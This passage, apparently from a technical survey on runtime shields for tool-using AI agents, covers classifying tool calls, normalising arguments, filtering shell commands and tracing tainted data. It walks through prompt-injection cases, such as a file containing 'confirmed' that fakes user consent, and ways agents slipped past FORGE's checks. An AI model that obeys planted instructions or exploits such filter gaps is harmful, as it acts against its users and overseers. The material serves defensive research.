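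This is harmless for weather reports, but it could do harm with payments. Suppose a payment service transfers 600 to Anna and returns a receipt with a missing field. ToolGate would discard the receipt, leave the record unchanged and try another payment tool. Anna would receive 1,200, which breaks R3, but the record would show only one payment of 600.

ToolGate's safety theorem does not exclude this. It assumes that the first record satisfies a chosen invariant and that every contract is sound in the following sense:

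for all S and r: if S satisfies P_t, r = Exec(t, S) and Q_t(S, r) holds, then GoodState(Update_t(S, r)).

Exec(t, S) is the result of running t, and GoodState means that the record is well typed and consistent. The theorem's conclusion is that every reachable run is safe and that every record in it satisfies the invariant. Liu and colleagues sketch a proof by induction on the steps.

In this theorem, a step is "safe" if an accepted result satisfies Q_t and enters the record through Update_t. But ToolGate accepts only results that satisfy Q_t and always records them through Update_t, so every step is safe by definition. The theorem guarantees that the record stays consistent and free of unchecked results. It doesn't require the record to match the real files and accounts, or the contract to list every effect. It also assumes that the tool and the record determine the result, although the outcome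 of delete_file can depend on a link that isn't in the record.

The precondition also cannot distinguish a deletion in /tmp from one in /prod, because it depends only on the record and the published algorithm checks it before the arguments exist. The contracts draw on the tools' official documentation, so they can repeat its errors.

The experiments measure how often agents complete their tasks, not how often they cause harm. With GPT-5.2 on three groups of tasks from the benchmark MCP-Universe, the average success rate was 57.0% with both checks, 52.5% without the precondition, 46.2% without the postcondition and 37.6% without either. The checks rejected 29.4% of all calls, 17.6% before the tool ran and 11.8% afterwards. A shield can count only the calls rejected before the tool ran as blocked. To use such contracts, it would need preconditions that include the arguments, and after a rejected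 result it would have to assume the worst about what the tool had done.

### Code, trials and language models

Source code is better evidence than documentation, but automatic analysis can miss many tools. *When Neither Side Confirms* includes an audit of 40 code repositories in which two people listed the tools by hand and found 319 destructive ones. The study's extraction program had found 188 of these and flagged only 54 as destructive. It often missed tools that developers had registered through wrappers or generated from tables. The audit did not sample all repositories equally, so these counts do not give rates for the whole collection.

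The shield can handle the 131 tools that the program never found, because an MCP server must list its current tools on request and the shield can give the catch-all letter to any tool without a row. The other 134 need a more cautious analysis that records the worst case whenever it reaches code it can't interpret.

Engineers can also run the tool in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system, recording all network traffic and comparing the files before and after the call. The trials for delete_file should include a link, a folder with one protected file and a connection that breaks during the call. A trial can show that an effect exists, but it can't justify leaving one out, because the sandbox may lack, for example, the synchronisation program that spreads deletions to other computers. Logs of past calls can't justify leaving out an effect either.

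A language model can draft a row from the documentation and code, but the quality of the draft depends heavily on how the request is worded. When Shi and colleagues asked their model whether a description was consistent with the code, it caught only 47% of the 197 real inconsistencies in their hand-checked sample. When they asked whether the two were inconsistent, it caught all 197, but 21% of its alarms were false. They combined the two questions to get a better balance, but the second question alone is better for a shield because a false alarm only reduces precision. Similarly, an engineer should ask the model for every effect a tool could have and remove an entry only on strong evidence.

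The strongest reason to remove an entry is a barrier that makes the effect impossible. If a firewall blocks the PDF converter from reaching any outside address, the converter cannot upload a file, whatever its code contains. Model Context Protocol likewise recommends network controls or sandboxing, rather than hints, for anyone who needs a guarantee that a tool can't leak data.

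## Sorting arguments into classes by parsing and typing

The effect table has one row for each tool, but R1 treats two calls to delete_file differently if only one of the paths lies under /prod. α therefore has to sort the calls to each tool by their arguments. For the call transfer("Anna", "600.00") it takes five steps:

1. Parse: α checks the call against the schema and extracts the payee and the amount.
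2. Normalise: it replaces each value with a standard form. "Anna" becomes account 4471, and "600.00" becomes 60,000 cents.
3. Type: it confirms that 4471 is a valid account identifier and that 60,000 is a valid amount.
4. Evaluate: it answers a fixed list of yes-or-no questions. The amount is over 100, it is not over 1,000, and the payee is on the approved list.
5. Assign: the answers determine the cell, and the cell determines the letter.

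If any step fails, the call gets the catch-all letter. The engineer records the type of each argument in the tool's row beforehand, because the standard form depends on it:

| Type | Standard form | Typical predicate |
|---|---|---|
| Enumeration | one word from a fixed list | the currency is EUR |
| Amount | whole cents in one currency | the amount is over 1,000 |
| Path | full path with all links resolved | the file is under /prod |
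| Address | full address, with mailing lists expanded | every recipient is inside the company |
| Identifier | key of a record in a database | the payee is on the approved list |
| Code | a plan in a small, fixed language | the plan only reads files |

The body of an email fits none of these types, since R4 depends on what the text means to a reader.

### Computing the cells

A cell is a combination of yes and no answers that at least one value can produce. *Symbolic Automata* (2023), which uses the name "minterm", defines cells for any finite set Γ of predicates. For each subset S of Γ, form the condition

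all predicates in S are true, and all predicates in Γ \ S are false,

and keep it if some value satisfies it. Two different cells disagree on at least one predicate, so no value lies in both. Every value lies in some cell, which gives every well-typed call a letter, as C1 requires. Each predicate is also a union of cells, so an engineer can rewrite a rule about amounts and payees as a rule about letters.

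The three predicates for transfer have 2³ = 8 combinations of answers. Two of them are impossible, because an amount over 1,000 is also over 100. The other six are the cells:

| Amount | Approved payee | Other payee |
|---|---|---|
| up to 100 | cell 1 | cell 2 |
| over 100, up to 1,000 | cell 3 | cell 4 |
| over 1,000 | cell 5 | cell 6 |

For longer lists of predicates, an SMT solver can find the impossible combinations. This is a program that determines whether any values satisfy a logical formula about numbers or other data. The computation starts with a single cell that contains everything and splits it with one predicate after another:

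```
cells = [true]
for p in predicates:
    halves = [c and p for c in cells] + [c and not p for c in cells]
    cells = [h for h in halves if solver(h) != "unsatisfiable"]
```

Discarding impossible halves early saves a lot of work. Ten different thresholds on one amount have 1,024 combinations but only 11 cells, and the loop finds them with 110 solver queries. If the solver runs out of time and returns "unknown", the loop keeps the half, because keeping an empty cell only wastes some space, while dropping a non-empty one would leave real calls without a letter.

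The method needs predicates that a solver can handle. *Active Learning of Symbolic Mealy Automata* (2025) describes two suitable families. The first consists of equalities of the form x = i and their combinations using "and", "or" and "not", which suits enumerations and identifiers. The second is built the same way from intervals and suits amounts. For example, if amounts are stored in whole cents, "over 1,000" is the interval from 100,001 upwards.

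Researchers who study games over infinite data use a similar translation. *Boolean Abstractions for Realizability Modulo Theories* (2023) replaces each statement about data, lᵢ, with a yes-or-no variable sᵢ and adds a formula that excludes impossible combinations:

φ_B = φ[lᵢ ← sᵢ] ∧ φ_extra.

*From Realizability Modulo Theories to Synthesis Modulo Theories Part 1* (2023) gives an example in which the infinitely many values of a number x reduce to three cases: x < 2, x = 2 and x > 2. A player can win the translated game exactly when it can win the original. *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories* (2024) can therefore pass the translated rule to an ordinary synthesis program to obtain a shield. *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields* (2025) uses the translation to explain why some rules have no shield.

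The extra formula is essential in these games because the system chooses some of the values itself. Without the formula, its strategy could rely on a number that is over 1,000 but not over 100. For tool calls, a leftover impossible cell does no harm because it is a letter that no call maps to.

### Keeping the number of cells down

A set of n independent predicates has 2ⁿ cells, more than a million for n = 20. *Simulation Algorithms for Symbolic Automata* (2018) notes that computing the cells for all of an automaton's predicates at once is exponential in the number of its transitions. Computing the cells for each tool separately avoids much of this growth. Five tools with three predicates each have at most 5 × 2³ = 40 cells, whereas the fifteen predicates together could have 2¹⁵ = 32,768.

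The engineer can also leave out every predicate that no rule uses. R3 doesn't mention an approved list or a threshold of 100. If R3 is the only rule about payments, only "over 1,000" matters among the three predicates, and it gives two cells. These cells identify any single payment that breaks the cap, but adding up several payments to Anna requires comparing data across calls.

Now suppose the company also requires confirmation for payments over 100 to payees who are not on the approved list. All three predicates then matter, but the shield still needs fewer than six letters. Leaving the daily total aside, cells 5 and 6 can share a letter because the cap forbids both. Cell 4 needs its own letter because its payments require confirmation, and cells 1, 2 and 3 can share a third because no rule restricts them. The rules treat all payments with the same letter alike, so merging causes no spurious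 blocks.

Omitting a predicate that a rule uses reduces precision. Without the approved list, cells 3 and 4 merge, and the shield must require confirmation for both.

### Predicates in AgentSpec

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language for such checks. Each rule specifies a triggering event, the predicates to check and a response, such as stopping the agent or asking the user. In one example, the agent must ask the user before any transfer for which the predicate "is to a family member" is false. Other predicates test whether a command is destructive, whether an object that a robot is about to throw is fragile, and whether an obstacle is within n metres of a car.

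A rule applies only if all its conditions hold, so it covers a union of cells. But AgentSpec's predicates are ordinary Python functions, and a solver cannot determine which combinations of their return values are impossible. To compute cells from these predicates, an engineer would have to specify by hand which combinations are impossible or keep every combination.

Wang and colleagues wrote 25 rules for a benchmark of 750 requests for risky code. The agent tried to run a program 422 times, and a rule applied in 333 of them. Of the other 89 cases, 58 came from two categories in which the programs did not contain the fault. Excluding these two categories, a rule applied in 91% of cases. Each rule targeted a kind of risk that the researchers already knew about, so this rate does not apply to new kinds. For a household robot, the rules reduced the completion rate for hazardous tasks to zero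 in all ten categories and the rate for safe tasks from 58.6% to 54.3%. Evaluating the predicates took less than 3 milliseconds on average.

Some of the code predicates are approximate. One rule matches any program that both sends a request to an untrusted website and produces output, without checking whether the output contains the downloaded data. The researchers also had OpenAI's o1 model write the rules. Its rules caught 87% of the risky programs and missed some of the others because o1 had listed only the sensitive files and folders that appeared in its examples.

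A predicate also needs a safe default value for when its argument is missing. *NOMOS* (2026), which turns written policies into checks on tool calls, describes predicates that should forbid a call but evaluate to false when the argument is missing. A rule attached to the wrong argument then never blocks a call. *NOMOS* compares the names in each rule with the tools' schemas, which takes milliseconds and doesn't require a language model. Its checks repaired or rejected 29 of 79 candidate rules for an airline and 7 of 53 for a retailer.

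### Looking up the record behind an identifier

An identifier shows little about the record it refers to. A reservation number, for example, doesn't show whether the customer may cancel the booking, so the predicate has to query the database. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, tested such predicates on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. Its airline tools carry out well-formed calls even when the airline's policy forbids them. In 78% of the failures, the final database was wrong although no tool had reported an error.

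Their filter consists of gates, each of which is a function

g(tool name, arguments, database state) → {allow, reject}.

A gate only reads data and involves no language model. If it rejects a call, the agent receives the reason and can try something else. The researchers audited the gates by comparing each rejected call with the benchmark's reference solution. They counted a rejection as correct if the reference solution also avoided the call:

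| Calls the gate should reject | Rejections | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| cancellations that the fare, timing, insurance or flown segments rule out | 161 | 161 |
| changes to a record the agent has not read in this session | 90 | 70 |
| baggage changes with a wrong price or an improper removal | 42 | 2 |
| changes to the number of passengers | 9 | 9 |

With these four gates, the success rate of gpt-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, rose from 29.6% to 42.0% over 250 runs. Repeating the test with new random seeds and three times as many runs gave almost the same gain. The improvement was largest on the 26 tasks in which a gate rejected something, from 13.8% to 33.1%. The stronger gpt-5.2 rose from 61.2% to 71.6% overall, but that test was not repeated, and the lower end of the confidence interval for the gain is close to zero. The gates did not improve success on the benchmark's retail tasks,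 where the tools enforce many of the rules themselves.

A deterministic check can still be wrong. In the audit, 40 of the 42 baggage rejections blocked a call that the reference solution makes, which reduces precision. Gate crashes are a more serious problem for a shield because the program then lets the call through. Reddy and colleagues chose this behavior to avoid new false blocks, but it violates C1. The method also works only for rules that can be decided from the current data and arguments, which excludes rules that need legal interpretation or human judgment.

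*LEANGUARD* (2026) checked calls on τ²-bench against a policy written in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. Unguarded agents made at least 33 forbidden calls and guarded agents made none, with no significant change in task success.

*Soteria* (2026) checks an entire plan before any of it runs. For a call to tool a with arguments v, a program verifier has to prove

Σ(s) ∧ g ⇒ P_a(v),

where Σ(s) contains the facts known at that point of the plan, g is the condition under which the plan makes the call, and P_a is the tool's precondition. A proof covers every value that the arguments could take there. It requires the agent to commit to a plan first, whereas α can classify calls that the agent improvises.

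### Why normalisation affects soundness

A predicate about files must be true of the file that the tool will reach, because the text the model wrote is only a description of that file, and often one of many. Write target(v) for the object a tool reaches when it receives the value v. A normaliser N is sound if N(v) identifies target(v) whenever N returns a result. If N cannot identify the target, the call gets the catch-all letter.

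Relative paths are a common source of error. The path "orders.db" refers to different files depending on the folder in which the tool runs, so N needs that folder as an input. The path "/tmp/../prod/orders.db" begins with /tmp but refers to /prod/orders.db, because ".." stands for the parent folder. Links such as /tmp/current in the earlier example have the same effect, but the path does not show it.

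Email addresses have equivalent spellings too. Case does not matter after the @ sign, and whether it matters before the @ sign depends on the receiving mail server. One address can also stand for many people, as with the mailing list that included a supplier. N must then return the full list of recipients, and the call counts as internal only if all of them work for the company.

A web address can redirect to another, and the remote server may choose the destination only when the request arrives. N cannot resolve such an address in advance, so the tool should not follow redirects automatically. It can return the new address as a response, and the agent can then propose a second call, which the shield checks like any other.

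The damage from a mistake in N depends on the predicate. If N fails to map a second spelling of a payee's name to the standard form, a shield with a list of blocked payees can let through a payment to one of them, whereas a shield with a list of approved payees only blocks a legitimate payment. This is a good reason to define the permitted classes by what they contain and leave everything else in the restricted class. But an approved list is still unsafe if N gives two different payees the same standard form, so N may treat two spellings as equal only if the tool does.

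### Between the check and the execution

A correct result can be out of date by the time the tool runs, which security engineers call a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes the typical case, in which an agent validates a file or web page, the content changes, and the agent acts on its old copy. For agents that operate a web browser, *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) traces the problem to the lack of a single step that both checks and acts. The language model can take several seconds to choose an action, and the page may change in the meantime. Checking again immediately before the action leaves less time for a change but does not rule one out.

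A better remedy is to execute the normalised call that the shield checked. If the shield has resolved "Anna" to a particular address, the mail program should receive that address and not look up the name again. The call c in C4 is then the normalised call, and the model's original wording no longer matters.

Files need more care, because somebody can replace a folder with a link after the shield has resolved the path. The tool can avoid this by keeping the folder open and working inside it through a handle, which is the operating system's reference to that folder. In *ParseGap*, Li (2026) tested a similar method for commands that write files. The program, ShellPlan, opens the folders on the path one at a time, refuses links and inspects the file before changing it. In 1,000 rounds during which another process kept swapping a folder for a link, no write landed outside the permitted workspace,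 although 741 rounds ended in an unhandled error.

Some tools accept only names, and some run on servers that the company does not control. If an outsider could change the target during the gap, the model must include the worst outcome as a possible successor.

### Arguments that contain code

Some tools take a whole program, such as a shell command or an SQL query, as their argument. No checker can determine the effects of every program. Suppose a checker could always determine whether a script would delete a file under /prod. For any program P that deletes nothing, we could write a script that runs P and then deletes a file there. The checker's answer would show whether P ever finishes, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide this for every program.

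A simple SQL query is easier to analyse than a shell script. But a statement that changes a table can set off a trigger, which is code stored in the database, so the text of the statement may not show everything it does.

The engineer can soundly give every code argument the catch-all letter, but this disables the tool. Another sound option is to define a subset of the language small enough to analyse completely and give the catch-all letter to everything outside it. For SQL, the subset might contain only read queries on listed tables, without calls to stored code. Often the company can also replace the tool with narrower ones. For example, a tool that looks up an invoice by its number takes an identifier, which α can handle.

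For shell commands, the subset alone is not enough because the checker and the shell can parse the same command differently, as Li found in tests on eight coding agents. ShellPlan avoids this by translating a command once into a typed plan, checking the plan and then executing it directly, without a shell. It also lists the permitted options and arguments for each of 20 common utilities. An earlier version without these lists admitted 32 of 55 test cases in which a permitted utility had a forbidden effect.

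Li proves that ShellPlan executes only the plan it has approved. Li also proves that the plan can start only certain programs and write only certain files, assuming that the listed utilities behave as specified and the software outside the workspace is trustworthy. The first result corresponds to C4, and the second provides the kind of evidence about effects that C2 needs.

ShellPlan admitted none of 4,174 attack cases, but it also refused to approve 12 of 161 harmless, read-only commands without a human. In a test with ten language models and no human to approve refused commands, the agents completed 74 of 100 harmless tasks, compared with 93 without a filter. Six leading models completed 56 of 60, while four smaller ones completed 18 of 40, apparently because the smaller models were worse at rephrasing a refused command. How much harmless work ShellPlan admits also depends on how the agent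 writes its commands. In one set of recorded runs, it admitted 343 of 456 read-only steps. In another it admitted none of 108, because every command began by changing the folder, which is outside the subset.

### CARE: covering the whole shell at the price of errors

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, take a different approach. CARE attempts to classify any shell command and accepts that some of its answers will be wrong. It first rewrites the command in a standard form, using a fixed number of rules and running nothing. It then parses the result and computes four scores between 0 and 1:

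- The semantic score depends on the kind of program, from read-only to destructive.
- The path score depends on the files involved and on whether the command reads or writes them.
- The pattern score comes from 139 rules for known risky patterns.
- The structure score rises with features such as nested commands.

The total is

score = 0.3 · semantic + 0.3 · path + 0.3 · pattern + 0.1 · structure.

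CARE allows a command that scores below 0.15, denies it at 0.35 or above, and issues a warning in between. For example, a harmless command to copy a folder to another computer scored 0.3 × 0.40 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.345. After a warning, CARE denies the command if one of the scores provides strong evidence. Otherwise it asks a language model, which allowed the copy.

On 220 dangerous and 329 safe commands, CARE detected 75.9% of the dangerous ones and blocked 0.9% of the safe ones, in 2.3 milliseconds on average. A language model that classified every command detected 67.3% and blocked 11.3%. Removing CARE's semantic score, which reflects what a command does, lowered its detection rate to 42.3%, and removing the path score, which reflects where the command acts, lowered it to 52.7%.

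The language model inside CARE was less helpful against commands that another copy of the same model had written in response to harmful requests. Of 600 such commands, 74.8% ran successfully in a sandbox with no filter. CARE reduced this to 52.5%, but a version that treated every warning as a denial reduced it to 37.3%. Liu and colleagues suggest that CARE's model was too lenient because it shared the style of the copy that wrote the commands.

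By the paper's estimate, based on its main results, if 100 of 10,000 commands are dangerous, CARE stops about 76 of them, misses 24 and blocks about 90 safe ones. CARE may be worth adding to a sandbox, but "CARE allows it" cannot serve as a safe letter, because CARE also allows some dangerous commands.

Part of the problem is how CARE treats commands it does not recognise or cannot parse. A program missing from its list gets a semantic score of 0.35. If nothing else raises the score, the total is 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.105, and CARE allows the command. It automatically denies a command it cannot parse only if the text contains other signs of high risk. A sound α would give both kinds of command the catch-all letter. CARE also leaves the gap between check and execution to other defences, and it examines each command in isolation, so it cannot recognise harm that arises only from several commands together.

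## Finding hazards that the classes hide

Parsing and typing sort a call by its own arguments, and two calls can end up with the same letter although the rules permit one and forbid the other. Write (h, c) for the situation in which the agent proposes call c after history h. Two situations (h, c) and (h′, c′) form a distinguishing pair if

φ(h) = φ(h′) and α(h, c) = α(h′, c′),

but the rule permits c after h and forbids c′ after h′. If c and c′ are the same call, this is the earlier case of two histories that should not share a state.

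The shield has to give both calls the same verdict, so it either blocks one of them spuriously or permits a violation.

### Five kinds of loss

An alphabet built from schemas can leave out five kinds of information. Each row of the table gives a distinguishing pair for the office assistant, assuming no earlier payments that day:

| What is left out | Permitted | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| An argument | transfer("Anna", 600) | transfer("Anna", 6,000) |
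| A relation between two arguments | transfer("Anna", 600), if Anna's limit is 1,000 | transfer("Ben", 600), if Ben's limit is 200 |
| The origin of a value or instruction | delete_file("/prod/orders.db") after the employee answers "confirmed" | the same call after the assistant reads a file that says "confirmed" |
| Earlier events | emailing the opening hours to a customer after reading the canteen menu | the same email after reading the salary table |
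| The state of the environment | emailing the salary table to a mailing list of employees | the same email after an administrator adds a supplier to the list |

The first pair arises if the letter for a transfer records only the payee. The second arises if the company replaces the common cap in R3 with a limit for each payee. If Anna and Ben are both on the approved list, their payments fall into the same cell (over 100, up to 1,000, approved payee). Each predicate behind that cell depends on only one argument, so no combination of their values shows whether the amount exceeds the payee's limit. The engineer has to add a predicate that compares the two arguments, amount ≤ limit(to).

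Earlier events matter even when every single step looks harmless. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents*, describe an agent that investigates a failed software release. It may select an unreviewed version, record a review and send live traffic to the selected version, but live traffic must never reach an unreviewed version. Compare two runs:

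- select(unreviewed), record(review), route(production)
- select(unreviewed), route(production)

Both runs end with the same call, and every call is on the list of permitted actions, so a filter without memory cannot distinguish the safe run from the violation.

A record of all earlier calls still leaves out the environment. Zhu and Wang tested 48 pairs of workflows, each with a harmless version and one that drifts from the approved task. One of the filters they compared received the complete history, the planned next steps and the rules about their order. It still let every step run in 11 of the drifted workflows, because the violations lay outside that information, for example in a resource beyond the task's scope or an outdated permission.

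Their own mechanism also checks these facts. It ties each permission to version numbers for the policy and the relevant state, and the agent needs a new permission when either number changes. In the mailing-list example, a change to the list would force the shield to look up the members again. The mechanism prevented every forbidden state in the 48 drifted workflows and completed all the harmless ones. Because the researchers wrote the workflows, this result is weak evidence of how often agents drift or how the mechanism would perform on other tasks.

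### Ray's test of origin

A tool call's origin is easy to overlook because an attacker can ask for the same call that the user might have requested. AgentDojo, a benchmark for this kind of attack, gives agents tasks in banking, travel, messaging and office work, and plants malicious instructions in the text that the tools return. Ray used it to test whether a language model that judges tool calls considers their origin.

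Ray took the final call from 97 user tasks and 26 attack tasks and built a pair of situations around each call. The call, its arguments and the text of the instruction are identical in both. In the authorised situation, the instruction comes from the user and an unrelated control text comes from an untrusted tool. In the unauthorised situation, the two texts swap places. The judge gives each situation a risk score s, and the measure is

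concordance = P(s_unauthorised > s_authorised) + ½ · P(s_unauthorised = s_authorised).

A judge that sees only the action gets the same input twice. Its scores always tie, so its concordance is 0.5 by design, no matter how capable it is. With the context included, Ray's three local models performed very differently:

| Model size (parameters) | Unauthorised scored higher | Equal | Unauthorised scored lower | Concordance |
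|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0 | 123 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 3 billion | 15 | 108 | 0 | 0.561 |
| 7 billion | 116 | 6 | 1 | 0.967 |

The largest model clearly used the origin of the instruction, while the 3-billion-parameter model ignored it in 108 of 123 pairs. Concordance reflects only which score in a pair is higher, and both scores could lie on the same side of the blocking threshold, so a concordance of 0.967 doesn't mean that the judge would block 96.7% of unauthorised calls. Ray also notes that the labels depend on a declared policy, under which only the user can grant authority, and that the test doesn't measure accuracy on natural runs.

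The test supplied the source of each text. A deployed shield needs a trusted record of that source. With this record, a program can check the source without calling a language model.

### Turning origin into a finite label

In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) keep this record outside the agent. Their program, FORGE, stores each message, tool call and tool result as an event. When a new event e appears, FORGE adds DependsOn(e, e′) for every earlier event e′ that went into e. A message from a language model depends on all the messages in its context.

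The rules are written in Datalog, a language that derives new facts from a database of known ones. Two rules are enough to trace untrusted text:

```
Tainted(e) :- UntrustedInput(e).
Tainted(e) :- DependsOn(e, e'), Tainted(e').
```

The sign ":-" means "if", and a comma means "and". An event is tainted if it is untrusted input or depends on a tainted event. Because the second rule refers to itself, it follows chains of any length. Two similar rules define HasSecret, which traces sensitive data, and a final rule combines the labels:

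```
Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
```

Suppose the office assistant reads a supplier's document with a planted instruction, reads the salary table, and then proposes an email to an outsider. The email depends on both files, so it gets both labels and FORGE blocks it. R2 is stricter than the rule FORGE applies here because it forbids the email even without the supplier's document, so R2 needs only HasSecret.

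The record of events grows throughout the run, but two yes-or-no labels sort external emails into only four classes, which α can use as letters. For a single agent that keeps everything in its context, φ needs two bits, one for whether anything untrusted has entered the context and one for whether anything sensitive has. A fixed group of agents with separate contexts needs two bits for each agent.

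As with the successors in C2, an extra dependency only makes the analysis less precise, but a missing one can hide a violation. A missing starting label can also hide one, because Datalog treats every fact it cannot derive as false. If nobody has marked a source as untrusted, the rules above treat it as trusted. It is safer to list the trusted sources and mark all others as untrusted.

FORGE guarantees that an action never runs if the rules forbid it, provided that FORGE intercepts every relevant action before it takes effect and that the recorded facts are correct. Palumbo and colleagues note that the second condition can fail when a tool starts several tasks at once, because FORGE may check an action before it has recorded all the tasks' messages.

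### Labelling contexts and labelling arguments

A single label for the whole context is sound but can be very restrictive. After the assistant reads a supplier's document, everything it does is tainted, including an email to an address the employee typed into the original request. Palumbo and colleagues therefore also trace individual arguments. A destination is "anchored" if it appears in the user's request or a list kept by the operator, and a tainted message may go only to anchored destinations.

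This rule needs an addition for calls with no destination, because "every destination is anchored" is trivially true of them. FORGE denies a tainted call that leaves the tool's destination field empty. For actions such as deletions, it also requires that the user asked for that kind of effect.

The researchers compared both approaches on AgentDojo, using an agent based on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The policy with one label per context came from FIDES, an earlier system. Each configuration completed five rounds of 97 harmless tasks and 949 attacked runs. In the results below, the system also repeated the user's request after each batch of tool outputs, which is a simple defence in itself:

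| Additional defence | Harmless tasks completed | User tasks completed under attack | Attacks that took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% |
| List of permitted tools, chosen by a language model | 73.4% | 69.5% | 3.1% |
| FORGE, labels for the context | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.3% |
| FORGE, origin of each argument | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.2% |

Tracing arguments nearly doubled the number of completed tasks without a measurable loss of security, but the completion rate on harmless tasks was still 21 percentage points lower than with repeating the request alone. The remaining attacks under both FORGE policies made the agent recommend a particular hotel in its final answer, which FORGE didn't check because it isn't a tool call. If a rule applies to replies to the user, a shield has to treat those replies as actions with their own letters.

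In a separate small test with GPT-4.1-mini, FORGE prevented the agent from emailing secret data in all five trials under each of three settings, while a warning in the prompt failed in all five. On the customer-service tasks of τ²-bench, three leading models completed an average of 81.5% of airline tasks with FORGE and 74.7% without it. For retail tasks, the averages were 87.4% with FORGE and 86.3% without it. The median check took less than a millisecond.

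Origin alone doesn't always identify the right target. If a user asks an agent to delete the largest file, that file's name comes from the same tool-returned listing as every other file's name. FORGE recomputes which file is the largest and compares it with the agent's choice. Palumbo and colleagues found two ways around this check. After deleting the right file, the agent can request a new listing, in which another file is the largest. A search can also return only the attacker's file, which is then the largest in its list. They added a rule that denies the deletion if a different file is the largest in any listing in the context.

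FORGE's rules also didn't cover a hotel's price or rating. A user wanted a highly rated Paris hotel under a certain price, and an attacker asked for the most expensive one on the same dates. FORGE permitted the attacker's booking because the hotel was in the trusted catalogue. This happened in 3 of 4,745 attacked runs, all without the repeated request.

### Searching for a pair and repairing the abstraction

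An engineer can search for such gaps systematically. For each letter, start with a situation that the rule permits, then change one thing at a time: an argument, the source of a text, an earlier event or a fact about the environment. If the rule now forbids the call but the letter and abstract state have stayed the same, the two situations form a distinguishing pair. For predicates that an SMT solver can handle, it can search for two sets of arguments x and y with

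cell(x) ∧ cell(y) ∧ permitted(x) ∧ ¬permitted(y).

There are four ways to repair a pair.

Splitting the letter works if the shield can observe the difference before the call runs. It is the natural fix when the abstraction omits an argument, a relation or a current fact, such as who is on a mailing list. The split adds letters and requires the shield to evaluate one more predicate, sometimes with a database query. For example, an abstraction with 1,024 abstract states and 40 letters, eight for each of five tools, has a table of up to 40,960 entries. A new predicate for one tool adds at most eight letters, which raises the maximum to 49,152 entries.

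A bit of abstract state can record an earlier event or where data came from. For R1, φ can set the bit "confirmed" only after a response from ask_user, so text in a file no longer counts as confirmation. φ must also check the question, because a yes to "Shall I order lunch?" doesn't confirm a deletion. The extra bit can double the number of abstract states, which would give the table in the example up to 81,920 entries. φ would also have to update the bit correctly after every response.

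Some rules require the shield to store a value. If the company wants a separate confirmation for each deletion, the shield has to store the confirmed path and compare it with the path in the next deletion. With a single bit, confirmation for one database would allow the deletion of all the others, and using one bit per path could require an unlimited number of bits. A register can hold the path, but the register has infinitely many possible values, so the model is no longer a finite game. Running totals for each payee under R3 require arithmetic as well as storage.

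The engineer can also treat the whole class as hazardous. This adds nothing to the game, but the shield then blocks the safe calls in the class too. Baheri and Wei point out that the number of forbidden actions is a poor measure of lost autonomy, because forbidding a few actions at the start can prevent the agent from doing anything. Their algorithm forbids one action at a time, choosing the one that gains the most safety relative to the autonomy lost. It always produces a certified filter, but not necessarily the least restrictive one.

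### Counterexample-guided refinement

Engineers don't have to decide in advance how fine the abstraction should be. Counterexample-guided refinement starts with a coarse one and adds detail where it turns out to be necessary:

1. Solve the abstract game. If the shield blocks a useful letter, extract an abstract path from that letter to an unsafe state.
2. Check whether real calls and responses can follow this path.
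3. If they can, the hazard is real and the block stays.
4. If they can't, find the point where the path combines situations that cannot occur together, separate them and solve the game again.

The earlier model treats every file as confidential and so keeps the assistant from sending opening hours to a customer. The abstract path to the violation passes through the state "something confidential read", but the file the assistant actually reads is public. The engineer can separate public files from the rest if their labels are reliable.

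According to Zhu and Wang, such a check should return "allow" if it proves that every path in the abstraction is safe, and "deny" if it finds a real counterexample. If the abstraction contains an unsafe path that may not be real, the check should return "indeterminate", which also blocks the action.

They prove that more detail cannot undo a safety proof. Let T be the set of real continuations, and let A₁ and A₂ be a coarse and a finer abstraction that both cover it:

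T ⊆ A₂ ⊆ A₁.

If every continuation in A₁ is safe, so is every continuation in A₂ and T, because both are subsets of A₁. A real counterexample also remains, since it belongs to T and therefore to every abstraction that covers T. Refinement can turn "indeterminate" into "allow", but it cannot invalidate an earlier proof of safety. This assumes that the rules and state versions stay the same. Zhu and Wang did not implement a refinement program, so they have not measured how much precision it would gain.

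The same reasoning applies to a shield. After a split, the refined shield permits the new letters wherever the original shield permitted the old one. If every new successor corresponds to an old successor, the refined game stays within the old winning region. But the new model must still satisfy C2, so each new letter needs its own complete list of successors.

Refinement may also never terminate. If each file needs its own confirmation, the first counterexample might involve orders.db, the next invoices.db, and the next payroll.db. Eventually the engineer has to introduce a register or accept the spurious blocks.

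### Why an unsuccessful search proves nothing

Refinement searches the model for spurious paths, so it cannot find a hazard that the model omits. Testing real calls can reveal one, but tests cannot cover the infinitely many combinations of calls, histories and environments. If one in 10,000 of the situations that a letter represents is hazardous, 1,000 independent random samples will all miss the hazard with probability 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%. An attacker can deliberately look for the hazardous situations.

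The search may also reach the hazardous situation without flagging it. Palumbo and colleagues examined 1,368 retail runs on τ²-bench without FORGE. In 17 of them, the agent accessed product data before verifying the customer's identity, which the retailer's policy forbids. Thirteen of these runs received full marks because the benchmark grades the final result, not the order of the steps. A search that used those marks to decide what the policy permits would have found no distinguishing pair there.

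An SMT solver can prove that no pair exists among the facts its formulas describe. If the formulas omit a file-system link or a planted instruction, the proof doesn't cover it. Ruling out such hazards requires an argument for C2 based on what the tool actually does.

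## Free text and the limits of finite classes

R4 forbids personal data in email to outsiders. An alphabet of two letters, "contains personal data" and "does not contain personal data", is enough to express this rule, even though an email can contain any text. Ray's results imply that a filter can enforce R4 exactly if it always receives the correct letter for each email. Finding the correct letter is hard because it depends on more than the text of the email.

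### When two texts are equivalent

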